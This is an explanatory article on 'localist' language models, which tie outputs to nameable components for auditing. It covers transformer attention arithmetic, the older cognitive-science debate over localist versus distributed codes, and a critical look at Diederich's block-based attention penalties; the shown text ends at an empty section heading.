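# Localist language models: tying outputs to identifiable components so that they can be audited

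## What a localist unit is, and how a transformer produces its output

In a localist language model, identifiable components stand for things that a person can name. If the design works, a person can trace an answer to the component responsible for it. The name comes from Joachim Diederich, a researcher at the Brisbane company Psychology Network, who set out the design in four papers in October and November 2025. In *Localist LLMs A Mathematical Framework for Dynamic Locality Control*, Diederich (2025) promises internal patterns "traceable to specific rules", which experts and regulators could inspect to check that a model follows them.

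People want this because of cases like the one in *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which a healthcare chatbot reassures a user when it should have flagged a serious symptom. Suppose the chatbot had a component that represented only chest pain. An auditor could look up its value for that conversation. A value near zero would mean that the model never represented the symptom internally, and a high value would mean that the fault occurred later in the computation.

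A unit here is any component that someone singles out for inspection, such as a single number inside the network, a particular combination of numbers, or a larger part. In a localist representation, each concept has a dedicated unit or group of units. A distributed representation encodes each concept as a pattern over many units, so each unit helps represent many concepts. Ordinary language models learn largely distributed representations, and following one model from input to output helps show why this makes auditing difficult.

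### From text to the next token

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", "blue" should get a high probability and "refrigerator" a low one. In practice the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probabilities, a program uses them to pick a token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. A paragraph of advice is therefore a few hundred separate outputs, each with its own computation.

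The standard architecture is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and adds information about the token's position. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, the model that *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025) used for its experiments. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network (usually called an MLP), which works on each position separately.

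Attention is where localist LLMs intervene, so its arithmetic matters. An attention head multiplies the list at each position by three learned matrices and gets three shorter lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own. Each dot product is a single score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

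aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / τ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the head's result is the weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all, each with its own matrices.

The number τ is the temperature. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 1, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1, the first position gets more than 99.99% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues fixed the divisor at the square root of the key's length, a square root of 8 in their model, because dot products of long lists tend to be large and a softmax over large scores is hard to train. Diederich treats temperature as a control, with 1.0 for distributed operation and 0.1 for localist operation.

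A layer adds its results to the list of numbers it received. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream, and describe it as a communication channel through which all the layers pass information to one another. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) gives the bookkeeping in one line, which in words is:

stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the layer's heads + output of its MLP

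After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities.

Attention weights give an auditor limited information, for two reasons. First, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a head's attention weights determine which positions information comes from, while separate matrices determine what the head copies and how it writes the result. If a head puts 90% of its weight on the word "chest", the auditor knows the source of the information but not its content. Second, by the later layers the stream at "chest" often also holds information about other tokens, which earlier heads put there.

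Every contribution adds to the residual stream, so one can itemise the final total, but removing one contribution would not simply lower the total by that amount. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on a Columbia University computer science site, explains that a change at one layer alters the input to all the later ones, which respond in non-linear ways, so their contributions change too. The itemised total is accurate for the computation that took place, but the auditor has to run the model again without a contribution to find out what it would have done.

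### Training, penalties and perplexity

Training sets the numbers in all these matrices. A loss function scores the model's predictions on training text, with a lower loss when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters step by step to bring the loss down. Nothing in that loss favours a model that people can read. A designer who wants one can add a penalty:

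total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

In a localist LLM, training penalizes attention that strays outside its semantic block, a group of token positions or input categories that the designer treats as one meaningful unit. The locality dial, λ, sets the weight of this penalty when it is added to the prediction loss, and training favors the lower total. Suppose model A has a prediction loss of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.5, while model B has a loss of 2.1 and a penalty of 0.1. With λ = 0, training favors A. With λ = 1, the totals are 2.5 for A and 2.2 for B, so training favors B. B has the lower total only when λ is above 0.25. Attention can therefore still stray outside its block where this reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds to the weighted penalty.

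Perplexity is the usual measure of how much a language model's predictions worsen when it is made readable. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as the standard metric for comparing language models independently of any application. To compute it, one averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual tokens of a text, then exponentiates the average. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, but the text must be one that the model did not see in training, or the result will overstate how well it predicts. Perplexity does not measure interpretability, so two models can have the same perplexity even if one has units that match their labels and the other has none.

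### Four symptoms in two codes

Now give the chatbot four concepts to represent, and two ways of doing it.

| Symptom | Four dedicated units | Two shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1, +1 |
| Fever | 0, 1, 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Rash | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Cough | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

A single dedicated unit is enough to determine whether the user has mentioned a particular item. If the first dedicated unit is at 1, the user has mentioned chest pain. If the first shared unit is at +1, the user could have mentioned either chest pain or fever. The auditor can still decode the shared code exactly, but needs both units and the table to do so, and a trained network doesn't come with a table.

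Deletion separates the codes further. Set the first dedicated unit to zero and chest pain vanishes, while fever, rash and cough stay as they were. If the chatbot's warning vanishes too, the warning depended on that unit. Set the first shared unit to zero and chest pain and rash both become (0, +1), while fever and cough both become (0, −1). All four symptoms have suffered, and a change in the chatbot's answer could be due to any of them. (The clean result for the dedicated unit assumes that nothing else in the network carries news of chest pain. In a real model that needs checking.)

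Users often report more than one symptom. With dedicated units, chest pain and cough together give (1, 0, 0, 1). The shared code uses half as many units, but if its patterns simply add, the same pair gives (0, 0), which is also the result for fever and rash together and for no symptoms at all.

The residual stream has no privileged basis, as Elhage and colleagues observe, and this complicates every attempt to find dedicated units in a transformer. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. If the fever unit is at (1, 0) and the rash unit is at (0, 1), rotating them by 45 degrees moves fever to (0.71, 0.71) and rash to (−0.71, 0.71). This loses no information, but neither number stands for a symptom any more. Each symptom now corresponds to a direction, a fixed combination of the two numbers. An auditor who checked the stream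 one number at a time would wrongly conclude that it held no dedicated units, which is why directions count as units too. Individual neurons in the MLPs have a different problem, which researchers call polysemanticity. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the series in which Elhage and colleagues published, networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron.

### What "black box" means

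A neural network is a black box only in the sense that the meaning of its numbers is unknown. Anyone who has the model's files can inspect every parameter and intermediate value exactly.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes on proving properties of networks, illustrates the point with two small networks. Each takes two numbers, passes them through three neurons and returns one number. The first network's weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and a little algebra shows that it always returns the larger input. The second has the same structure but weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, compared with about a dozen in this network.

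### Tracing, explaining and verifying

That second network is a useful example for separating three promises that discussions of auditing often treat as one. ARI, for instance, defines interpretability as the study of "understanding, tracing, and explaining" what causes a model's behaviour.

Tracing an output means following one computation back to the parts that produced it. For the inputs 4 and 9, the first neuron contributes 0.75 to the result, the second 8.21, and the third nothing, and a constant adds 0.07. These add up to the full output of 9.03, so the trace is complete, but it explains little because nobody has said what the second neuron is for.

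An explanation describes what the network is doing in terms that a person can use and apply to new cases. The three results above suggest the explanation that the network returns roughly the larger of its inputs. This is short and useful, and it fits all the evidence so far.

Verifying means establishing that a stated property holds for every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tried. The explanation fails this test. With the printed weights, inputs of 10 and 0 give 10.85, which only roughly matches the larger input. For −5 and −5, all three neurons are at zero and the network returns 0.07, although the larger input is −5. Traces on positive inputs would not have revealed this error, however many were run.

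For real systems, Bollig gives fairness in lending as an example of a property that can be stated precisely enough to verify. The network must not use sensitive features when it assigns credit. One way to state this is that any two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature must get the same decision. But nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and "gives sound medical advice" looks no easier to define. Large networks are also harder to verify, since a method that works on three neurons may be hopeless on millions of parameters.

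Diederich claims that localist operation produces attention patterns that can be traced to rules, makes the mechanism interpretable to people, and lets experts "verify rule adherence through attention inspection". But inspecting attention on one input is tracing, and repeating it on a thousand inputs is testing. Verification would need an argument that covers every input, and his framework relies on a mathematical theorem to provide it.

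### Where a unit's label comes from

Someone has to label each unit, and proposals differ on when that happens. Diederich does it before training. He divides the input into blocks for categories such as entities, relations and markers of time, and the penalties then push attention to follow these divisions. It remains an open question whether the trained model uses each block in the way its label implies.

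A designer can also train a chosen unit to match its label. The training examples are annotated with notes such as "mentions chest pain: yes", and the loss rises whenever the unit's score does not match the note. This ties the unit to the concept on the annotated examples, but the score can still carry other information, and it may not track the concept on unfamiliar text.

Another approach is to train an ordinary model and look for meaning in its components afterwards. Elhage and colleagues did this with very small transformers and found attention heads that help the model use earlier text to predict what comes next. They named them induction heads and reported that such heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. This approach doesn't raise perplexity, because the names describe what the model learned by itself. But each name rests on the cases the researcher happened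 to examine, as "returns the larger input" rested on three examples.

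## The older argument for and against giving each concept its own unit

Long before transformers existed, cognitive scientists were building small networks to model how people read, remember and recognize things, and they disagreed about whether a word or a face should have its own unit. Feldman and Ballard helped start the discussion in 1982 with *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*, which proposed networks of simple units working in parallel. Most models of the mind at the time followed the design of a serial computer. McClelland (1988) credits Feldman and Ballard with introducing the term "connectionist models".

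Localist networks were appealing in large part because they were easy to interpret. Green had complained that the units and connections of a typical network, unlike the variables and rules of older models, do not correspond to anything. Goldsmith (1998) answered that localist models, such as Feldman and Ballard's, map fairly transparently onto claims about the mind. A short commentary, *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), went further, arguing that distributed representations normally cannot be interpreted and so contribute little to psychology.

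Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) made the classic case for shared codes in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter that also supplied the standard definitions of both kinds of code. They granted that one unit per entity is the most straightforward scheme and the easiest to understand. But they warned that this understanding "can often be illusory", and the warning applies to language models with little change. Someone who has wired a network by hand knows what each unit stands for, but the labels don't explain the network's behaviour if it comes from the whole pattern of influences among the units.

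### Finding a unit for a new concept

A network with dedicated units needs a free one for every new concept. Feldman (1982), in *Dynamic connections in neural networks*, worked on how a network could supply one by strengthening connections it already has, and later researchers called this recruitment learning. (Diederich's localist LLMs have a recruitment step too.)

Hinton and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others. In their example, a new concept needs a unit connected to six particular others. Any given unit has a 1 in 100 chance of being connected to each of the six, so its chance of being connected to all six is one in a trillion. The chance that at least one of the million units fits is therefore one in a million.

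Feldman's solution was to link concept units indirectly, through layers of intermediate units. Each unit has 100 million paths of just two connections, or about 100 to every other unit in the network, so a path between any two concepts almost certainly exists and the network can reserve the units along it. Hinton and colleagues accepted that this works but considered it wasteful, because a reserved intermediate unit uses only one of its 10,000 outgoing connections. They also disliked the all-or-none decision about when something counts as a new concept. In a shared code, one pattern can split gradually into two as small changes to the weights accumulate. They admitted that choosing a good pattern for a new concept was also difficult, because a random one would require large changes to the weights and disrupt what the network had already learned.

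The part of this argument about wiring is about brains. A transformer's matrices connect every number in a position's list to every unit in the next part of the layer, so a designer who adds a unit does not have to search for one with the right connections, though someone still has to decide when a new concept should get its own unit.

### How many concepts fit

Twenty on/off units can represent 20 concepts if each concept has its own unit, or up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) if each concept is assigned a pattern across all the units. In general, n units can represent n concepts the first way and up to 2ⁿ the second.

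This somewhat overstates the shared code's advantage. Dedicated units also have 2ⁿ patterns of activity, which record which concepts are present together. A code that assigns every pattern to a single concept has none left for combinations, which was the problem with the healthcare chatbot's two shared units. The number of units a shared code saves therefore depends on how many concepts are present at once.

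Hinton and colleagues made the point with a formula for the information that a unit carries, in bits, if it is on for a fraction p of the time:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A unit that is on half the time carries one bit, while a unit dedicated to a rare concept, which might be on one time in a thousand, carries about 0.011 bits. Critics who made this argument conceded that dedicated units may be reasonable where a large fraction of them are active at once. Language looks like the opposite case, because a sentence about chest pain involves very few of the concepts a language model needs.

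Their best example of the saving is the position of a dot on a flat surface. Divide a square into a 10 by 10 grid with one unit per cell, and 100 units can distinguish ten positions along a side. Now give each unit a circle instead, with a radius a fifth of the square's side, and scatter the circles at random so that they overlap. A dot that crosses the middle of the square passes through about 40 circles. The set of active units changes whenever the dot enters or leaves one, so the same 100 units now distinguish about 80 positions. For n units with zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions,

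accuracy ∝ n · rᵏ⁻¹

while the accuracy of the grid grows only as the kth root of n. For a feature with six dimensions, such as an edge in three-dimensional space, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32. Each unit has become vaguer, and the units together have become more precise. The scheme fails when several dots crowd into the same circles, because many arrangements of dots then produce the same pattern.

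Vocabulary seems to be where dedicated units are hardest to do without, since the spelling of "cat" gives no clue to its meaning. With one unit per word the problem disappears. Hinton and colleagues showed that shared units can cope too. In their scheme each middle unit responds to a whole set of words, and it supports every feature of meaning that belongs to any word in its set. A feature switches on only if all the active middle units support it. When the input is "cat", every active set contains "cat", so its own features always pass. A feature that does not belong to "cat" passes by accident with probability

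f = (1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ

where p is the share of words that have the feature, w the number of words in each set and u the number of active sets. If 1% of words have the feature, with 40 words to a set and ten active sets, f is about 0.000013, and the network handles four times as many words as it has middle units. If 10% of words have the feature, f rises to about 0.85 and the scheme is useless. Sharing again depends on sparseness, this time in the features of meaning.

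### Generalization and interference

Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too. Hinton and colleagues argued that this inference happens automatically when concepts share units. A toy example with made-up numbers shows how.

Suppose each ape activates two units, one shared by all apes and one of its own, and all weights start at zero. To learn that chimpanzees like onions, the network has to raise its output for chimpanzees from 0 to 1, so it adds 0.5 to the weight of each active unit. Gorillas also activate the shared unit, so their output rises to 0.5 without any training on gorillas. The network then learns that gibbons dislike onions. Its output for gibbons is 0.5 and should be 0, so it subtracts 0.25 from the weight of the shared unit and from that of the gibbon unit. The output for gorillas falls to 0.25. Hinton and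 colleagues expect a person's estimate of whether gorillas like onions to fall in the same way, though perhaps not to where it began.

The output for chimpanzees has also dropped, from 1 to 0.75, although the new fact was about gibbons. More training on chimpanzees would repair this by moving weight onto the chimpanzee's own unit. The drop comes from the same overlap that produced the useful guess about gorillas, and Hinton and colleagues call this interference when the items are unrelated. Patterns that don't overlap would prevent both the drop and the generalization. With a dedicated unit for each ape, the chimpanzee's weight goes to 1 and stays there whatever the network learns about gibbons, and the gorilla's stays at 0.

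In larger networks with heavily shared codes, learning new material quickly can erase the old, an effect known as catastrophic interference. Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, responded by appealing to two complementary learning systems, one fast and one slow. The defenders of shared codes therefore did not think that a single heavily shared code could handle everything.

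Localist networks can also generalize, by spreading activity between units. The chimpanzee unit can pass some of its activity to the gorilla unit, so that the network makes some use of its information about gorillas. Hinton and colleagues admitted that this makes localist and distributed networks hard to tell apart, since in both of them a concept activates many units. The remaining difference is that the localist network has one unit that serves as a "handle" for the concept. An auditor would want that handle, but spreading activity makes it harder to interpret, because a half-active gorilla unit might mean only that the conversation is about chimpanzees.

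*Connectionist modelling in psychology* (Page, 2000), subtitled "A localist manifesto", developed this reply at length. Page proposed a general localist model with many of the properties credited to fully distributed ones, and argued that psychologists should prefer localist modelling. The journal printed commentaries alongside the article. Plaut and McClelland objected that theorists have too few constraints if they may stipulate a unit for any meaningful entity, and that models should learn which representations a task needs. Phaf and Wolters, in *A competitive manifesto*, suspected that Page had mixed up the contrast between localist and distributed models with a contrast between ways of learning, because his localist models learned by competition between units and the rival models learned by association. Beaman (2000), in *Neurons amongst the symbols?*, thought the larger question was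 which level of explanation suits a given domain. Page replied in *Sticking to the manifesto* (2000) that none of this threatened the viability of localist models. He held the same view in 2016, when he published *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*.

### Losing a unit

If a concept has only one unit, losing that unit means losing the concept. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 three-letter words to 20 randomly chosen meanings through 20 shared units. After long training, it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. When they removed one shared unit at a time, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests (1.4%), spread over several words. If each word had instead had its own unit, removing one would have caused an error every time that word was tested, or in 5% of all tests if the words came up equally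 often.

The network also recovered surprisingly well from damage. Random noise in its connections cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and retraining then raised accuracy much faster than the original training had from the same level. Accuracy also improved on words left out of the retraining. Hinton and colleagues treat this recovery as a signature of a shared code, since every weight helps to store every word.

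But using 20 shared units for 20 words saves no units, so this network provides evidence about resistance to damage and little about capacity. The damage result is also weak evidence against localist models in general. The LibreTexts online textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* attributes the resistance to using many units per concept, and a localist model can do the same by keeping several copies of each dedicated unit, as most localist theories do.

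The kind of error matters more for auditing. In 83 of the 140 cases, the network produced the exact meaning of another word, because the connections among its output units had changed a slightly wrong pattern into a familiar one. Some people with brain damage make similar mistakes, such as reading "peach" aloud as "apricot". A network with a damaged shared code can therefore give a complete, plausible wrong answer with no sign that a part is missing.

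### Neurons that respond to one person

Both sides also drew on neuroscience. A neuron dedicated to one person is called a "grandmother cell", a name that Zimmer (2009) traces to a story the scientist Lettvin told his students. In the story, a surgeon removes from a patient's brain all the cells for his overbearing mother. The patient still remembers that the blintzes he used to eat were wonderful, but he has no idea who cooked them. Most scientists came to regard such cells as fiction. The Bristol psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thought they had given up on the idea too soon, and argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009) that findings from neuroscience are compatible with localist models.

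The most famous finding came from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The study involved eight people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers noted which pictures made a neuron respond. In later sessions, they presented three to eight different views of whatever those pictures showed, each view six times for one second at a time.

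They recorded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from clusters of neurons that the electrodes could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8% of the pictures shown. Fifty-one responded selectively to a particular person, landmark, animal or object across different views. One neuron fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the other 80, which included pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. A third signal responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, in a patient who thought both buildings were the Opera House.

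Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that the code is sparse and explicit rather than spread over a very broad population of neurons. They explicitly did not claim that a single neuron codes for only one thing. Eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object, although six of those eight were clusters, in which two neurons with different preferences could produce the same result. The pictures shown in half an hour also cover only a tiny part of what a person can recognize.

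Their remaining reason is statistical. Suppose that a patient can recognize 10,000 people, places and things, and that each neuron stands for one of them. A set of 94 pictures would then include the right one for fewer than 1 neuron in 100. But 64 of the 343 single neurons, nearly one in five, responded to at least one picture. Electrodes miss neurons that stay silent, and the interviews favoured familiar subjects, so the true gap is smaller, but it probably wouldn't disappear.

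*Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland's 2010 reply to Bowers, makes the same point with a later estimate from Quian Quiroga's group. This region of the brain has about a billion neurons. If each familiar object activates about 2 in every 1,000 of them, then some 2 million neurons take part in representing it, and each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 objects. Bowers had suggested that those could all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that the estimate concerns the share of distinct stimuli that activate a neuron, which is at least 0.2%. If that share amounted to just one thing, a person could recognize at most 500 things.

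A neuron that responds to several things would not refute Bowers either. His question was whether a neuron "codes for more than one thing", whatever else it responds to. In a well-known reading model with a unit for each word, for example, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", but that unit still stands for "blue". Plaut and McClelland complained that Bowers never defined "codes for". Their best interpretation was that he meant where the network stores its knowledge, in the connections of one unit or of many, whereas recordings measure activity. In the reading model, deleting the unit for "time" leaves the network unable to recognize "time" as a word. No one tried a similar test on the Aniston neuron, and under this interpretation only such a test could settle what the neuron codes for.

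High selectivity leaves two further gaps. In an earlier experiment on monkeys, one neuron of 850 fired for only one of 27 faces, but it might have been responding to a feature that no other face in the set had. And to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing, one would have to test it on everything. Artificial networks allow far more testing than patients do, which makes the later measures of selectivity practical. Bowers and two colleagues object to the experiments in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, where they say that the issue is how people identify familiar stimuli.

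### What counts as one thing

Plaut and McClelland thought that localists had a worse problem than the recordings, which was deciding what should get a unit. A slice of toast that Bowers ate one morning is an individual thing, just as a grandmother is, but he had never seen it before and could recognize it only because he had seen other slices. If toast in general gets a unit, the localist has to decide whether to add more for the kinds of bread, the ways of toasting, and the choice between butter and Marmite. Wherever the localist stops, the units will miss some distinction that matters in some context. If every slice gets its own unit instead, recognizing a new slice depends on the units for many old ones together, and Plaut and McClelland say that this is no longer a localist representation.

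Bowers argues that the theory was only ever about familiar items. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he repeats the point from his 2009 article that nobody had proposed single neurons for novel faces or thoughts. That answers the slice-of-toast objection, but it leaves most everyday recognition to some other mechanism, and the theory still needs a boundary for the category of toast.

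This seems to me the hardest of Plaut and McClelland's points to answer as an objection to a theory of the mind. It is easier to answer for a designer of an auditable model, who can choose which concepts need units and stop there. But a unit for chest pain has the same value whether the cause is a strained muscle or a heart attack, so a chatbot that answers the two differently must represent the difference somewhere else.

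### Networks with both kinds of code

Page defined localist models as models that have localist representations, and said that they can also have distributed ones. McClelland and Rumelhart, two of the main advocates of distributed representations, published a reading model in 1981 that fits this definition. Its bottom layer has units for the strokes of letters, its middle layer has units for letters in each position, and its top layer has a unit for each word. The middle layer is localist for letters but distributed for words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit serves many words. Plaut and McClelland conclude that a code is localist or distributed only relative to a specific set of entities, so calling a model localist is incomplete without naming those entities.

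Hinton and colleagues, who argued for shared codes, made concessions too. They described their own proposal as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", with separate modules for different kinds of content and shared codes inside each. To represent the fact that chimpanzees like onions, one module might hold whoever does the liking and another whatever is liked. Each role would then have a fixed place, but the concepts that fill the roles would not. They also acknowledged that certain local models have several of the virtues they claimed for shared codes.

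Plaut and McClelland went further and accepted that training can produce selective units on its own. Where similar inputs need similar outputs, networks tend to learn dense, overlapping codes, which help generalization. Where similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in recognizing words and faces, the codes become sparser and interfere less. Bowers had written that a core claim of the distributed approach would be false if such networks learned sparse or local codes. Plaut and McClelland replied that the approach had never had a core claim about how many units should be active, and that it leaves this to learning.

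This allowed for hybrids, in which a designer gives dedicated units to the few concepts that someone will need to inspect and lets the layers beneath share units for everything else. The reading model already works this way. It recognizes a word through the connections between that word's dedicated unit and the shared letter units below.

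## Localist LLMs that confine attention to blocks of text

Diederich's localist LLMs are a hybrid of this kind. Most of the network remains an ordinary transformer with shared codes, and the penalties act only on its attention. Suppose the healthcare chatbot tells a user to call an ambulance. If the design works, an auditor will find nearly all the attention behind that warning on the part of the conversation about chest pain.

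### Blocks and anchors

The designer first divides the input into semantic blocks, so that every part belongs to exactly one block. For medical text, Diederich (2025, *AILA*) suggests blocks for anatomical regions, diseases, treatments and times. For legal text, he suggests blocks for case citations, statutes, procedural rules and factual claims.

Each block then needs anchors, the token positions that represent it. The idea comes from a slightly earlier paper about prompts, *Rule Encoding and Compliance in Large Language Models* (Diederich, 2025). Companies often give a chatbot its rules as text at the start of a conversation, and Diederich analysed which ways of writing them should attract the model's attention most reliably. A rule such as "if chest pain, then advise emergency care" contains the markers "if" and "then", which separate the condition from the consequence. Diederich argues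 that because the markers recur in the same form from rule to rule, the model learns similar keys for them, and queries match those keys more strongly than the keys of the surrounding words.

A designer can make anchors more distinctive or add more of them. Suppose a text of 20 tokens has one anchor with an attention score of 3, while the other 19 tokens score 0. At a temperature of 1, the anchor gets 51% of the attention. Raising its score to 5 increases this to 89%. Using four anchors that each score 3 instead raises their combined share to 83%, but each gets only 21%, so it is harder to say which one the model relied on. Extra anchors also lengthen the prompt. Diederich therefore recommends making anchors distinctive before adding copies.

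In a localist LLM, the designer looks for anchors that are typical of their own block and far from the anchors of other blocks. The margin, δ, measures how well this has worked. *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (Diederich, 2025) defines it as the lowest score among the right block's anchors minus the highest score among all other anchors. If a query about symptoms scores 5 and 4 against the two symptom anchors, and its highest score against any other anchor is 2, the margin is 4 − 2 = 2.

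### The penalty on weights

The original design penalizes the parts of each head's query and key matrices that handle each block. Write Qₕᵢ and Kₕᵢ for the parts of head h's matrices that handle block i, and V for the value matrix. Training then minimizes

total loss = prediction loss + Σₕ Σᵢ αₕᵢ (‖Qₕᵢ‖ + ‖Kₕᵢ‖) + κ‖V‖²

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a group. A group with weights of 3 and 4 has a norm of 5, so it adds 50 to the loss if α is 10 and 0.05 if α is 0.01.

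The query and key norms are not squared, so the push towards zero stays equally strong as a group of weights shrinks. If the group doesn't improve prediction enough to resist that push, all its weights go to zero and the head stops using the block. The value matrix has a squared norm, whose push weakens as the weights shrink, so they don't reach zero. Diederich's theorem gives a threshold, λ*, and each head should keep to a single block when the α values are above it. The penalty sum covers every block, including the one that the head is meant to use. That block stays in use if its weights improve prediction enough to outweigh their penalty, or if the designer gives it a smaller α.

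It is less clear which weights belong to a block. Diederich first described blocks as parts of the input space. One could reserve some entries of the embedding for symptoms and others for treatments, and each set of entries would then have its own rows in the query and key matrices. In the recruitment paper and in AILA, however, a block is a set of token positions. A standard transformer applies the same matrices at every position, so none of their rows belong to a particular position. The penalty on weights therefore makes straightforward sense only when blocks are parts of the input space.

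### Setting the locality dial

In the original design, the α values together form the locality dial. The designer can use one setting for the whole model or a separate one for each layer or head, so that some heads look things up within a block while others combine information freely. The setting can also depend on the task. AILA simplifies this to a single number from 0 to 1, λ, that scales all the α values.

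Diederich recommends an α of at least 10, a margin δ of 2.0 and a temperature τ of 0.1 for localist operation. For distributed operation, he recommends an α of 0.01, a margin of 0.1 and a temperature of 1.0. Values of α from 0.1 to 5 cover the range between. A position whose score is higher by δ gets exp(δ/τ) times as much attention, which is about 485 million times as much with the localist settings and about 1.1 times as much with the distributed ones. But the margin depends on matrices that the model learns, so a designer who aims for 2.0 may not get it.

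Diederich says that users can also turn the dial without retraining the model. It is hard to see how this would work for the penalties, because they are terms in a loss that the model no longer minimizes once training stops. Temperature, however, still affects attention after training. Diederich suggests training at a moderate temperature to keep learning stable, then lowering it when someone needs to inspect an answer. Halving the temperature sharpens attention as much as doubling the margin would, and the system could make this change for a single query.

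However, a lower temperature only concentrates attention on the positions that a head already scores highest. Suppose the right position scores 2 and a wrong one scores 3. The right position gets 27% of the attention at τ = 1 and less than 0.01% at τ = 0.1. The auditor would then see attention clearly concentrated on the wrong text.

### A direct penalty on attention between blocks

Diederich's later version, which he tried on GPT-2 Small, penalizes attention itself:

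total loss = prediction loss + Σ λ(ℓ) × cross-block attention in layer ℓ

This avoids the difficulty of assigning weights to blocks, because every attention weight links one position to another and either crosses a block boundary or doesn't.

The later version also finds the blocks automatically. It compares the embeddings of neighbouring tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It starts a new block where the similarity falls below 0.4, and keeps each block between 2 and 10 tokens long.

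The sentence "Chest pain began after heavy lifting" has six tokens if each word counts as one. If the similarities between neighbouring words are 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the second and fourth are below 0.4, so the blocks are "Chest pain", "began after" and "heavy lifting". The table gives invented attention weights for one head, with a row for each attending word.

| | Chest | pain | began | after | heavy | lifting | Outside its block |
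|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 1.0 | | | | | | 0 |
| pain | 0.6 | 0.4 | | | | | 0 |
| began | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | | | | 0.7 |
| after | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | | | 0.3 |
| heavy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | | 0.6 |
| lifting | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The cross-block attention adds up to 2.2, out of a total of 6. Averaging over positions would change the scale but not the direction in which training pushes. "Began" is the first word of its block and can't attend to later words, so it can avoid the penalty only by attending entirely to itself.

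How much this costs depends on the layer. The dial rises with depth according to

λ(ℓ) = λ_max (ℓ/L)^β

Diederich numbers GPT-2 Small's layers from 0 to 11, so L is 11. With λ_max = 1 and β = 5, the dial is about 0.02 in layer 5, 0.62 in layer 10 and 1 in layer 11. The same attention pattern would add about 0.04 to the loss in layer 5 and 2.2 in layer 11. The final three layers have 84% of the total weight. With β = 1, they would have 45%, and the dial in layer 5 would be 0.45.

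Diederich justifies the steep rise by arguing that early layers need free attention to build context, while the last layers settle on the next token, which is where an overseer most needs to understand the model. This resembles the hybrid reading model, with shared codes below and inspectable units above. But early layers can copy information between blocks with almost no penalty. When the model predicts the word after "lifting", the penalty pushes the last layer to attend only to "heavy lifting", where the residual stream may already contain information about the chest pain. An auditor who inspected only the last layer would miss the symptom that determined the answer.

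The automatic blocks have no labels either. "Chest pain" is easy to name, but "began after" is just two neighbouring tokens with similar embeddings. In the original design, a person chose the categories. The later version's blocks are somewhat less clear, but a program can find them in any text.

### Changing the rules

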